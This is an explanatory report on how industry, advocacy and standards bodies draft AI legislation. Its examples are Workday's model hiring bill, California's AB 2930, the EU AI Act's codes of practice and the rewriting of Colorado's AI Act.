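# How Privately Drafted Bills, Codes and Standards Become Binding AI Law

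## How text written outside government becomes law

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) often begin as documents written outside government. Software companies, trade associations, think tanks, trade unions and civil rights groups draft bills and offer them to legislators, and committees of engineers at standards bodies agree on testing procedures that lawmakers later cite. These texts gain legal force only when a legislature enacts them or a public authority attaches legal consequences to following them. This process differs a good deal between the United States, where the states do much of the lawmaking on AI, and the European Union, which has one general AI law for all its member countries.

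### From bill to statute in an American state

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. Government agencies also issue binding rules, and judges develop law case by case, but a "state AI law" nearly always means a statute. A statute starts as a bill, which almost anyone may write, though as a rule only a member or committee of the legislature can introduce it. Staff lawyers put the text into the state's legal format, the leadership sends it to a committee, and the committee holds a hearing, considers amendments and votes. Many bills go no further. The rest go to a vote of the full chamber and then through much the same steps in the other chamber (only Nebraska has a single chamber). If the two chambers pass different wording, they have to agree on one version. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill, and legislators can override a veto, in most states with a two-thirds vote. Someone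 can change the wording at almost every step, so a sponsor who introduces an outside draft cannot be sure it will pass unchanged.

A statute's effect depends heavily on a few clauses besides its main duty, including the one that sets out who can enforce it. Some statutes leave enforcement to a public official, usually the state attorney general, who can seek fines. Others add a private right of action, which lets injured people sue. Companies tend to resist private rights of action because one prosecutor's office is easier to predict than many potential plaintiffs. A safe harbour protects a company from liability, fully or in part, if it follows a named framework. A state statute can also lose its effect without any change to its text if a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption.

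### Why legislators accept outside drafts

State legislators have little time to work out how to legislate on AI. Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. Ballotpedia's *Dates of 2026 state legislative sessions* lists 2026 limits of 35 calendar days in Oregon, 45 in Utah and 120 in Colorado, all of which meet annually. Only eleven states set no limit in any year.

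State legislators also have few staff to help them. In *The State of State Legislatures*, the State Innovation Exchange counted 4.4 staff for each state legislator, compared with 36.7 for each member of Congress. Part-time legislatures had 1.7 per legislator. These counts include all permanent and session staff, so the number who could draft a bill about machine learning must be much smaller. Legislators earned $34,074 a year on average, about half the median household income in their states. In 2021 the average state legislature received 3,036 bills and enacted 644.

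The shortage of time and staff varies by state. The National Conference of State Legislatures groups state legislatures by working time, pay and staff in *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures* (2021). It puts California and New York in its full-time group, Colorado and Texas in a hybrid group, and Montana among the four most traditional part-time legislatures, whose members usually need another income. An outside group with two lawyers and a finished draft can offer a Montana legislator help that a California legislator could more easily get from legislative staff.

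Knowledge of the technology is also scarce, and much of it is held by the companies that a law would regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites the legal scholar Gary Marchant's view that regulatory agencies lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate new technologies comprehensively, which is one reason they turn to the industry's own experts. This is presumably more true of part-time legislators than of agencies with permanent professional staff.

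The wish for uniform rules also leads legislators to adopt outside text. A company that sells one hiring tool in thirty states would rather meet one definition of "developer" than thirty, and a legislator may prefer wording that colleagues elsewhere have already tried. A model bill, a ready-made draft law that legislators in several places can copy or adapt, serves both. Federal preemption would bring uniformity more abruptly. President Trump called for a single federal standard "that supersedes all states" when he announced his administration's AI plan in July 2025. NCSL's committees were then preparing a statement urging the federal government not to preempt state AI laws.

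State legislators meet one another, and in some cases private drafters, through associations that handle model legislation differently. *AI Takes Center Stage at State Legislative Gatherings* (MultiState, 2025) compares them. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) passes resolutions on federal policy, which it does not intend as bills for legislators to introduce at home. The Council of State Governments collects laws that some state has already adopted so that others can borrow them. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organisation, writes model bills in task forces of legislators and private-sector members. More than 400 state lawmakers attended its 2025 annual meeting, where the task forces approved several model bills on AI, including one that would bar states from singling out AI for special taxes.

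In the same summer, the National Council of Insurance Legislators, whose members sit on state insurance and finance committees, took up a model act that would require a qualified human professional to make every decision to deny an insurance claim. The council's procedure calls for discussion at two more meetings before a committee vote. Model bills therefore don't always come from business or favour it. MultiState, which tracks state legislation for clients, was following 1,079 AI-related bills that year, which gives some idea of the demand for draft text.

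### General duties and outside detail in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is a regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly in every member country. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, adopted it. Its main duties apply to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and of "general-purpose" AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many different tasks.

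Many of these duties are broad. For example, providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The practical details are largely left to harmonised standards and codes of practice. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A code of practice is a voluntary document that companies can follow to show they meet their duties. Under *Article 56* of the Act, the AI Office, a part of the Commission, may invite model providers and national authorities to help draw up a code, while civil society groups, industry, academics and independent experts may support the work.

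This division of labour can delay the law when the outside drafters are slow. The European Parliament and Council passed the duties for high-risk AI systems in 2024, and most were due to apply from 2 August 2026. But the standards, written by committees that neither institution controls, were not ready, and neither were many of the national authorities. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, therefore moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

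### Four routes from private text to binding rule

Suppose someone outside government writes, "A developer shall test its system once a year." What this sentence legally requires depends on how it enters the law.

The most direct way is for a legislator to copy the text from a model bill. For example, a model bill might include a sentence requiring AI developers to test their systems every year. That sentence binds nobody until a legislature passes it and the effective date arrives. It then applies to every developer within the statute's scope and is as binding as one written by the legislature's own lawyers. Two states can enact the same sentence word for word and still have rather different laws, because the text around it can differ. One legislature may exempt companies with fewer than fifty employees, while another may define "developer" to include any business that customises a chatbot.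 One state may let injured people sue over a missed test, while another allows only a warning letter from the attorney general.

A governor or legislature can also appoint a group to write the text. In 2025 Delaware's governor signed a resolution directing the state's AI commission to draft a bill for the 2026 session on a "regulatory sandbox", a programme in which companies can try out new products under lighter rules. If a legislature passes such a group's draft, an annual test requirement in it binds developers just as firmly as it would in a copied bill. But the draft has a standing that a lobbyist's draft lacks, because the group's members hold a public commission. If companies and their critics both sit in the group, the draft is also a compromise between them. Legislators are free to rewrite it, but changing how often developers must test may lose them the support of whoever made concessions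 to get that term. The legislature still makes the legal decision, though in practice the appointed group may have made most of it.

On a third route, the sentence stays in an outside framework and never enters the statute. The legislature passes a general duty, such as a duty on developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm, and adds that following the framework counts towards meeting it. No developer has to run the annual test, but one that skips it loses the safe harbour and, if something goes wrong, has to show by other evidence that it was careful. The pressure to test depends on how much protection the safe harbour gives. It might be complete immunity, a presumption of reasonable care that the other side can rebut, or only one fact for a court to weigh. The statute may refer to a dated edition of the framework or to the latest one. If it refers to the latest, and the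 publisher changes "once a year" to "every two years", the practical content of the law changes without a vote by legislators.

Finally, a public authority can give a code or standard legal effect by recognising it, as the EU does with codes of practice and harmonised standards. Since the 2026 amendments, the Commission has assessed whether a code of practice for general-purpose models covers the AI Act's duties, taking account of the views of a board of national representatives, and published its conclusion. The current text of *Article 53*, as given by the European Commission, allows a provider to rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. A provider that adheres to neither a code nor a standard has to show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter of the code published in July 2025, so it must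 satisfy the Commission on transparency and copyright in some other way, as the European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The same sentence has more legal effect in a harmonised standard. Under *Article 40*, once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard, a developer that conforms to it has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities initially assume that the developer meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Using the standard is still voluntary.

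For its first two years, the Act let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the Union. The European Union removed this power in 2026, reasoning that codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity, so they do not need that kind of formal approval. The Commission can still impose common rules on model providers if it finds a code inadequate. If those rules required an annual test, the requirement would bind all providers, but as part of the Commission's rules rather than the code.

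Calling the code "voluntary" can mislead, as it can with an American safe harbour. The European Commission promotes the code by saying that signatories face less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means. A firm with a large legal department can afford those other means, but the recommended annual test may be the only way a small firm can afford to comply. For that firm, the recommendation is in effect a rule.

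### Regulatory capture

When parties draft the laws that will govern them, people naturally suspect regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971, arguing that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Dickinson, who teaches law at the University of Nebraska, applies this to technology. He argues that a badly designed restriction can bring large gains to a few established firms while spreading its costs thinly over a public with little reason to organise, so companies like Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them. He recommends passing fewer technology-specific laws and relying on older general ones, such as those on contracts, fraud and liability for harm.

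Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, take capture seriously but argue that people diagnose it much too readily. They define it as an industry deliberately and repeatedly steering regulation "away from the public interest" and towards its own, whether in the wording of the law or in the way officials apply it. They argue that anyone who alleges capture should state what the public interest is in that case, specifically enough for others to dispute and perhaps refute. The accuser should also show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Although their definition refers to industry, Carpenter and Moss allow that a labour union or an activist group could also capture a rule.

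This sets a high bar, and they concede that some real capture will go undetected. They accept this because looser standards are so easily satisfied. Following the economist Roger Noll, they point out that almost any regulation moves money from some people to others, so an investigator who looks for winners will always find some. An industry might gain from a rule through coincidence or an official's mistake, or because a rule that serves the public also happens to suit it. Documents can mislead as well. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railroad commission, because it could be made useful to the railroads and would come to share their views as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only what Olney expected, and establishing what the commission then did requires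 separate evidence.

A company's draft bill is in some ways better evidence than Olney's letter, because researchers can compare it with the statute. Identical or nearly identical wording, which researchers call text reuse, is good evidence that one document drew on the other. It bears mainly on the last part of the test, the industry's action. Judging the rest requires the bill's history as well as its wording. Suppose a trade group wrote the sentence about annual testing and a legislature enacted it unchanged. If the state previously had no testing rule and nobody had proposed a stricter one, the sentence probably moved policy towards the public interest, whatever the group's motives were. If the sentence replaced a requirement for independent testing every three months after a private meeting with the bill's sponsor, the case for capture is much stronger, though it would still need an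 argument that quarterly independent tests were worth their cost.

The public interest is harder to define when judging a statute than when judging an agency. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket that an agency is captured to the extent that special interests pull its policy away from the purposes of the statutes Congress has passed. But if the industry helped write a statute, the statute's purposes may themselves reflect the industry's interests. A critic then needs another measure, such as the bill's earlier versions, the harms legislators set out to address, or an estimate of costs and benefits.

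Capture also comes in degrees, which makes Dickinson's remedy look too hasty. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a wholly new policy and agency. It is weak when special interests have reduced the benefits of regulation but the public still benefits overall. Strong capture can justify repeal, but weak capture is a reason to repair the rule. Dickinson has other arguments for restraint that do not depend on capture, chiefly that lawmakers cannot foresee where a technology is going. But large firms' influence on a law does not by itself show that the public would be better off without it. A trade group might bargain a quarterly test down to an annual one, but the capture would still be weak if the annual test caught, at reasonable cost, faults that nobody would otherwise have looked for.

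## Workday's model bill on automated decisions

Workday sells payroll, finance and hiring software to large employers, including more than half of the Fortune 500. *Workday's Perspective on AI Regulation at the State-Level* (Laufer, 2024), a set of slides for state legislators by one of the company's policy managers, puts the share of US job applications that pass through Workday's platform at nearly one in four. A state law on AI in hiring would therefore regulate a large part of the company's business, and in 2023 and 2024 Workday gave legislators a draft of one.

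The public learned of the draft in March 2024 from The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*. The reporters' copy was labelled "confidential", although some legislators and their aides had apparently circulated the draft widely. Chandler Morse, Workday's chief lobbyist on the subject, had told a Maryland committee in October 2023 that he was holding active discussions in at least five state capitals. On 1 March 2024 another Workday executive presented the company's ideas to a multi-state working group of legislators that Connecticut state senator James Maroney had convened. Maroney had sponsored a data privacy law that many other states copied, partly through the same group, and he said he considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model bill.

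The Record found wording close to central parts of the draft in six bills from early 2024. Legislators introduced them in New York and Washington on 8 January, in Connecticut and Rhode Island on 7 February, in Illinois on 8 February and in California on 15 February. Clyde Shavers, the Washington sponsor, said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies, and had talked to a California legislator with a similar bill, because he did not want states to impose conflicting rules. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's press release for the California bill, AB 2930, quoted Morse saying that Workday was "pleased to have contributed to its development". Morse's efforts in Maryland did not produce a bill.

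A Workday spokesperson said the company did not lobby on AI governance in either Rhode Island or Illinois. That can be true even though the wording matches, because much of it was already public in California. Bauer-Kahan had introduced an earlier version, AB 331, in 2023, and it contained "a controlling factor", the phrase that later became notorious as Workday's. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5116* (2024) would require employers to notify people about automated tools, in a provision worded nearly the same as AB 331's. An Illinois legislator could have copied that wording from the California bill without speaking to anyone at Workday.

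It is unclear whether Workday wrote the phrase. The company was not on the list of AB 331's registered supporters in April 2023. Two months later, Workday's *Towards Trusted Innovation* (2023) called AB 331 "a promising benchmark" and singled out this part of it for praise. Workday may have suggested the wording to Bauer-Kahan before she introduced the bill, or it may have copied the wording from the bill into the template. Either way, the template carried the phrase to legislators in other states.

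### The "controlling factor" clause

The bills regulate AI tools that affect a "consequential decision", meaning one with serious effects on a person's life, such as hiring, lending, housing or health care. They put duties on developers, which make the tools, and on deployers, which use them. But the bills cover a tool only if it was specifically developed and marketed, or specifically modified, to make such decisions or to be a controlling factor in them.

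AB 331 left "controlling factor" undefined, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 331* (2023), an analysis for legislators, suggested a test. A tool is a controlling factor if its output ultimately determines the decision, so that a significantly different output would have led to a different decision. The committee's example was a credit score that could outweigh everything else in a mortgage application. Under this test, the bill also covers a tool that ranks 400 job applicants for a recruiter who approves the top ten for interview, because the recruiter would have approved ten other applicants if the tool had ranked them highest.

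An employer's lawyer would say instead that the software made a recommendation and a trained recruiter, free to reject any of the ten, made the decision. Workday's explanation of the clause supports that argument. Its spokesperson contrasted decisions that AI controls with those in which "an informed human is in the loop" and remains accountable for the result. A recruiter's click to approve might be enough to meet that description.

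The answer also depends on what the recruiter does. If she reads the ten files carefully and turns three people down, the ranking alone has removed the other 390 applicants, so the tool controlled the outcome for them but arguably not for the ten she read. Yet AB 331 required the employer to send its notice at or before the time it used the tool, when it could not know who would end up in which group. If she instead reads all 400 files and treats the score as one factor among several, the tool probably isn't controlling under any interpretation, though it may still have changed who got an interview.

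The bill's wording on development and marketing creates another loophole. A vendor that has always sold its ranking as advice to recruiters can argue that the bill doesn't cover the tool, however recruiters use it. A recruiter who pastes CVs into a general-purpose chatbot may also fall outside the bill, because the chatbot wasn't developed specifically for hiring.

Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told The Record that the clause "creates a loophole that swallows the entire law". That would be an overstatement if courts adopted the committee's test. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends civil liberties online, raised an objection that is harder to answer, that an employer does not have to tell applicants its tool exists if it decides the tool is not a controlling factor. Courts can clarify a vague definition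 when someone brings a case, but the applicant in 250th place would get no notice and so have no reason to bring one.

Workday justified this line by arguing that a tool that replaces human decisions is riskier than one that informs them, because it works faster, at greater volume and without human judgment. New York City's law on automated hiring tools takes a similar approach. Much of the business lobby thought even the "controlling factor" clause too broad. Nineteen trade associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed AB 331, and a business coalition later asked for the term to be clarified or narrowed in AB 2930. Workday was asking for more regulation than most of its corporate peers, but less than civil rights groups wanted.

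### Self-assessment, audits and the right to sue

Workday's model would have companies examine their own tools through impact assessments. Under AB 2930 as introduced, developers and deployers would each write one every year. A deployer's assessment had to describe the tool's purpose, data and outputs, and how people use those outputs. It also had to analyse possible harm to applicants by race, sex, age, disability and other traits, and set out the safeguards. In the recruiting example, the employer might compare the share of applicants over 40 who reach the top ten with the share of younger ones. An independent auditor could run the same comparison without the employer assessing itself. Scherer objected that letting the company that builds or uses a tool assess it creates an obvious conflict of interest.

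Workday replied that impact assessments are a "tried and tested tool", familiar from privacy law, while auditing was not ready. In its 2023 policy paper, it correctly noted that AI auditors had no agreed technical standards to audit against and no binding professional rules. But the lack of agreed standards weakens self-assessment at least as much, since a company is unlikely to fail its own assessment when it has no standard to meet. Workday presented it as a practical advantage that impact assessments "do not rely on still-nascent technical standards", and it was one for the companies writing them. Workday also called auditing promising in the medium and long term, so a bill could have required self-assessments at once and audits from a later date.

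The model also left out a private right of action. AB 331 had included one and died in the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. When Bauer-Kahan returned with AB 2930, she left enforcement to the attorney general, local prosecutors and the state's Civil Rights Department. Nobody gave an official reason for the change, but it may have been a response to companies' usual opposition to such clauses. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that most people who suffer discrimination at work expect to be able to sue. Workday pointed to enforcement by public agencies, but critics doubted that these had the staff or expertise. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2930* (2024) reported that California's Civil Rights Department lacked the staff to hold the enforcement hearings the bill provided for.

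Venzke's objection needs qualifying, because under AB 2930 a rejected applicant could still have sued under existing discrimination law, as amendments made explicit. But the applicant could not have sued over a missing notice or assessment, either of which might have revealed the discrimination.

*Mobley v. Workday* shows how existing law works without such documents. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued Workday after failing to get more than 100 jobs he had applied for through its software. He alleged discrimination by race, age and disability, and Workday said the suit had no merit. As *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers* explains, Mobley never applied to work for Workday itself, so the issue was whether a company that screens applicants for others can be liable. Workday argued that it cannot. In July 2024 a federal judge let the case go ahead on the theory that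 Workday had acted as the employers' agent. A month later, Laufer's slides for state legislators stated that developers do not make consequential decisions.

### How Workday stopped supporting AB 2930

When the privacy committee considered AB 2930 on 16 April 2024, Workday and Microsoft were on record as supporters. Workday's letter called the bill "a strong, pragmatic, and thoughtful regulatory framework". A coalition that included the advocacy group TechEquity and the service workers' union SEIU California would support the bill only if Bauer-Kahan amended it. The coalition wanted independent auditors and a definition that employers could not evade by having a person "rubber stamp" the software's recommendations.

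Bauer-Kahan did not require independent auditors, but she replaced "controlling factor" with "substantial factor" throughout the bill. The committee explained that "controlling" set too high a bar, though she did not want to cover algorithms whose role was too small to alter the outcome. By late June, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930* (2024), the bill defined a substantial factor as anything in the decision process "capable of altering the outcome". It also no longer required that someone had developed and marketed the tool for the purpose. The bill would therefore have covered the ranking tool in the recruiting example whether the recruiter approved the list in ten seconds or read every file with the scores beside her.

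Some of the other changes favored applicants and others favored businesses. Applicants gained the right to an explanation after the decision and a chance to correct wrong data. If an assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination, the company had to stop offering or using the tool until it had dealt with the risk. This gave the assessment some force, but it also gave the company writing it a motive to find little risk. Businesses got a narrower definition of discrimination, tied to what the law already forbids, and an assurance that their assessments would stay out of public records. The exemption for small employers rose from fewer than 25 to fewer than 55 employees.

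Several consumer and civil rights groups moved from conditional to full support. By 2 July, Workday and Microsoft were listed as neither supporters nor opponents. The opponents included ACLU California Action, EFF, Google, and the insurance and banking associations. Pluribus News' *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill* reported that Workday had publicly said it was moving from "endorse" to "support if amended" because of earlier changes to the bill. "This is not an outcome we welcome," Morse said. The removal of the word "controlling" is the most likely reason, since Workday had praised AB 331 for that feature, but the new duties may have mattered too.

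Amendments between April and August 2024 left AB 2930 covering little beyond employment. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists eight amended versions from those months. Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024) reports that the original bill had also covered housing, finance and legal services. On 31 August, about 15 minutes before the legislature adjourned, the Senate moved the bill to its inactive file, where it died. In September 2025 Bauer-Kahan paused its successor, AB 1018, to allow more talks with interested groups and the governor's office, according to the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025).

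In 2026 the California legislature passed a narrower bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, described in *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. It would bar employers from relying solely on an AI system to fire or discipline someone, and would require human review whenever the system was the primary evaluator. McNerney's bill would thus make human review a legal requirement, whereas under Workday's clause the presence of a person can exempt the tool from the law.

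None of the other five bills became law either. Connecticut's went furthest, passing the state senate in April 2024 before stalling in the House, where Governor Ned Lamont's opposition had made a veto likely. By 2026, Connecticut and California had passed other legislation on AI discrimination at work, according to LexisNexis' *AI’s Impact on Workplace Remains Focus for State Legislators*.

### Counting copied sentences

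Reporters found the six bills by reading them. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit et al., 2025), a joint project of the ACLU and Brown University, searched for copies by computer. It compared three model bills with 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions, 240 from Congress and 1,564 from the states, all introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. The model bills were Workday's, the Online Civil Rights Act of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and ALEC's Model State Artificial Intelligence Act.

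The software split each text into sentences and ignored those shorter than ten words. It then scored how closely each sentence of a model matched the text of a bill, based on the number of character insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other. Pham and colleagues called a bill "highly similar" to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80 per cent or more.

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to mid-April) | Total | Where |
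|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | Congress 5, Illinois 2, New York 2, Massachusetts 2, Washington 1 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 | Illinois 3, California 2, New York 1, Washington 1, Oklahoma 1, Rhode Island 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Indiana 1, North Carolina 1, Texas 1, Utah 1 |

Nine bills is under 3 per cent of even the 319 that the study classed as consumer protection and system regulation. With counts this low, the fall from five Workday-like bills to one could reflect a few legislators' choices, and the 2025 figure covers only part of a year. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition in 2024 may have contributed. Competition from Colorado's 2024 law is another possible cause. It gave legislators a template that a state had already enacted, and MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that at least 20 states proposed bills modelled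 on it in 2025.

The computer search confirmed most of The Record's findings and added an Oklahoma bill that the reporters had missed. But Connecticut's bill, SB 2, fell below the threshold, even though The Record had found that key passages matched Workday's draft almost word for word. Pham and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but their method could explain it in several ways. They analysed only the latest version of each bill, and Maroney was still revising his when the reporters read it. They also cut every bill longer than 5,000 words down to the passages around certain keywords, leaving 23 per cent of the text on average. If SB 2 was among those, most of its text was not compared.

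Even a perfect copy of SB 2 might have fallen short of the ten-match threshold, because the threshold counts matching sentences regardless of what they do. The definition that decides which tools a bill covers is a single sentence. A legislator could take that definition and four or five others from Workday, write the rest independently, and produce a bill that does what Workday wants without reaching ten matches.

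Text comparison can also miss a change that matters. The April 2024 amendment to AB 2930 changed one word in the definition of an automated decision tool, from "controlling" to "substantial". The sentence is about 235 characters long, so the two versions are more than 95 per cent similar on this kind of measure, and a computer search would treat them as the same text. But the change decided whether the recruiter's tool fell under the law, and it may have lost the bill Workday's support. High similarity is therefore weak evidence that a bill suits whoever wrote the model.

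The counts also cannot show who copied whom. Three bills from 2023 resemble the Workday model, which became public only in March 2024. Pham and colleagues say in a note that they cannot tell whether Workday had shared its draft earlier or had borrowed from those bills. The same question arises with the Lawyers' Committee's model, which came out in December 2023 but resembles four bills from that year. The ACLU had also taken sides, criticising Workday's model and endorsing a federal bill based on the Lawyers' Committee's. Still, the method is open enough for others to repeat, and the choices that most affect the result, such as the threshold, apply to all three models.

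### Rival drafts from civil rights groups and unions

That federal bill, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, is the clearest case of copying in the study. It follows the Lawyers' Committee's model almost sentence for sentence, except that the sponsors dropped a part on data security. It defines "independent auditor" and would have let individuals sue, the two main things critics found missing from Workday's draft. The Lawyers' Committee's model had twelve matches and Workday's had nine, all in state legislatures. Five of the twelve were in Congress, where the 2024 bill lapsed at the end of the session.

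The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union whose members include call centre staff, wrote a checklist rather than a finished bill. Its *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* lists what a good bill should contain, with examples. Such a bill would cover systems that "make or assist in" employment decisions, which would include the recruiter's ranking tool without any argument about control. It would also require bias testing and give workers a right to human review of any decision and unions a right to evaluate the systems independently. Other demands, such as a ban on using these systems to identify or punish union organisers, have no counterpart in the debate over Workday's clause. A legislator with no drafting staff would find the checklist less immediately useful than Workday's bill. The labour federation AFL-CIO set out to fill this gap, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)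 reported that it was planning a slate of model legislation for state leaders.

In its document, CWA also warns members about "Workday Bills", which it says legislators have introduced in at least eleven states, nearly twice as many as the computer search found. The list, which CWA took from a presentation by the Center for Democracy and Technology, includes Colorado, although elsewhere in the document CWA gives Colorado's law as an example of pro-worker legislation. Both descriptions are defensible because the law divides duties between developers and deployers much as Workday wanted, but its test for whether a tool is covered is "substantial factor".

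## Colorado's AI law and the working group that rewrote it

Maroney's SB 2 died in Connecticut in 2024, but much of its text became law in Colorado that May as SB 24-205. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic state senator who sponsored the Colorado bill, had taken part in a multi-state group that Maroney convened. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, organised the group's meetings. Outsiders could address its members, as Workday did on 1 March 2024, about six weeks before Rodriguez introduced his bill. Colorado's text did not include the company's "controlling factor" test, so the timing is weak evidence that Workday influenced the bill.

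Some of the ideas were older than the working group. *Lineage Entries*, by Winters, Cavello and Richardson, traces how the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a federal bill that Congress never passed, influenced Connecticut's SB 2. According to the law firm Goodwin's note *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, Colorado modelled its focus on "high-risk" systems on the EU's AI Act.

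The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined "algorithmic discrimination" as any use of AI that results in unlawful unequal treatment of, or impact on, a person or group. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent it. The law covered tools that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one. A tool was a substantial factor if its output helped with the decision and could alter it. A tool that ranks job applicants for a recruiter would have met that test easily.

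### Two failed attempts to amend the law

Industry objections began before the governor signed the bill. Marshall (2024), writing for the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, asked the governor to veto it. He argued that bias can come from the person who approves an automated decision as well as from the data, so Colorado should strengthen its existing civil rights laws, which apply in both cases. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024 "with reservations", according to the employment lawyers Argento and Gordon. He complained of a "complex compliance regime" and urged legislators to amend the law.

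In June 2024, the governor, the attorney general and the senator who sponsored the law published a joint letter promising to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026 (Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez, 2024). Among other changes, they proposed to focus the law on developers instead of the small businesses that use their software.

A task force of 26 people, including lobbyists and four legislators, spent the rest of 2024 on the problem. On 20 December the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force heard from both sides. Champoux (2024), in *Proposals to Improve SB24-205*, spoke for the Colorado Technology Association, the trade group TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. They wanted:

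- narrower definitions of four terms, including "algorithmic discrimination" and "substantial factor"
- a chance to correct violations before facing penalties
- an end to the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general
- disclosures to the attorney general only when he had reasonable cause to investigate
- a right for consumers to report concerns to the attorney general in place of their right to appeal to the company

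The *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, whose signatories included the ACLU of Colorado, the state AFL-CIO and Consumer Reports, defended the broad definition of covered systems, the consumer notices and the impact assessments. The task force's report recorded more disagreement than agreement.

Rodriguez introduced an amending bill on 28 April 2025, about ten days before the session ended. Technology companies and venture capitalists attacked it, and it failed. Weiser (2025), in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, asked legislators to delay the law and suggested that developers should have the duty to assess AI systems, since many deployers were unprepared for it. In a special session in August, legislators again failed to agree on amendments, mainly because of disputes over liability. One bill proposed joint and several liability, under which a person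 who wins a discrimination case can collect the whole award from either the developer or the deployer. Legislators agreed only to move the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

### The governor's working group

Polis appointed the next group himself. The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group* (2025) dates his letter convening it to 13 October 2025, and KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026) also reports that the governor appointed it. Goodwin instead credits a "bipartisan legislative committee", which can't be right because no legislator sat on the group. Goodwin may have been thinking of the earlier task force.

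The Gazette counted 19 voting and two non-voting members in the working group. The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado's AI regulations* (2025) counted 18, in three blocs: AI developers, organisations that use AI, and labour and advocacy groups. The first two blocs represented organisations that the law would regulate. Members included Loren Furman, head of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce; venture capitalist Adam Burrows; Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado; and Marissa Molina of the Community Economic Defense Project. According to MeriTalk, the governor's office told reporters that hospitals and school districts also had seats.

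Polis kept legislators and lobbyists out of the working group. This excluded Rodriguez, who had written the law, but not organisations that lobby. Furman runs one, and the Colorado Technology Association also had a vote. Business had helped shape the format too. The Chamber had proposed something similar in August, with a mediator, and Furman said she had suggested a professional facilitator a year earlier. She was one of only five people from the first task force who returned.

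In his letter, Governor Polis asked for policies that avoided ambiguity, encouraged growth and matched national standards, and he warned that "Colorado should not go it alone". EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from a privacy group that opposed the changes, points out that Polis had supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation. But the working group he picked included the ACLU and consumer groups, which would not simply agree with him. They could have refused to sign, and he could hardly have claimed a consensus without them.

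The group met in private for six months and worked through 11 drafts, according to Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players* (2026). On 17 March 2026 Polis announced a unanimous agreement, but Coltrain and Klamann report in *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations* that nearly every member voted yes subject to "targeted revisions", and the revisions they wanted might differ. Burrows said he was one of the few who accepted the text as it stood. Late disputes, including one over whether to exempt hospitals and insurers, had repeatedly delayed the vote, and talks were still going on the night before the announcement.

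### xAI's lawsuit

On 9 April 2026 xAI sued Weiser in federal court to block the 2024 law, which had not yet taken effect. xAI argued that the law violated its free speech rights, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied equal protection. On 24 April the US Department of Justice moved to join the case. It argued that the law "compels discrimination", according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On this theory, a company that must avoid unequal outcomes between groups will end up treating people differently by race or sex. Barnes & Thornburg link the intervention to President Trump's December 2025 executive order, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

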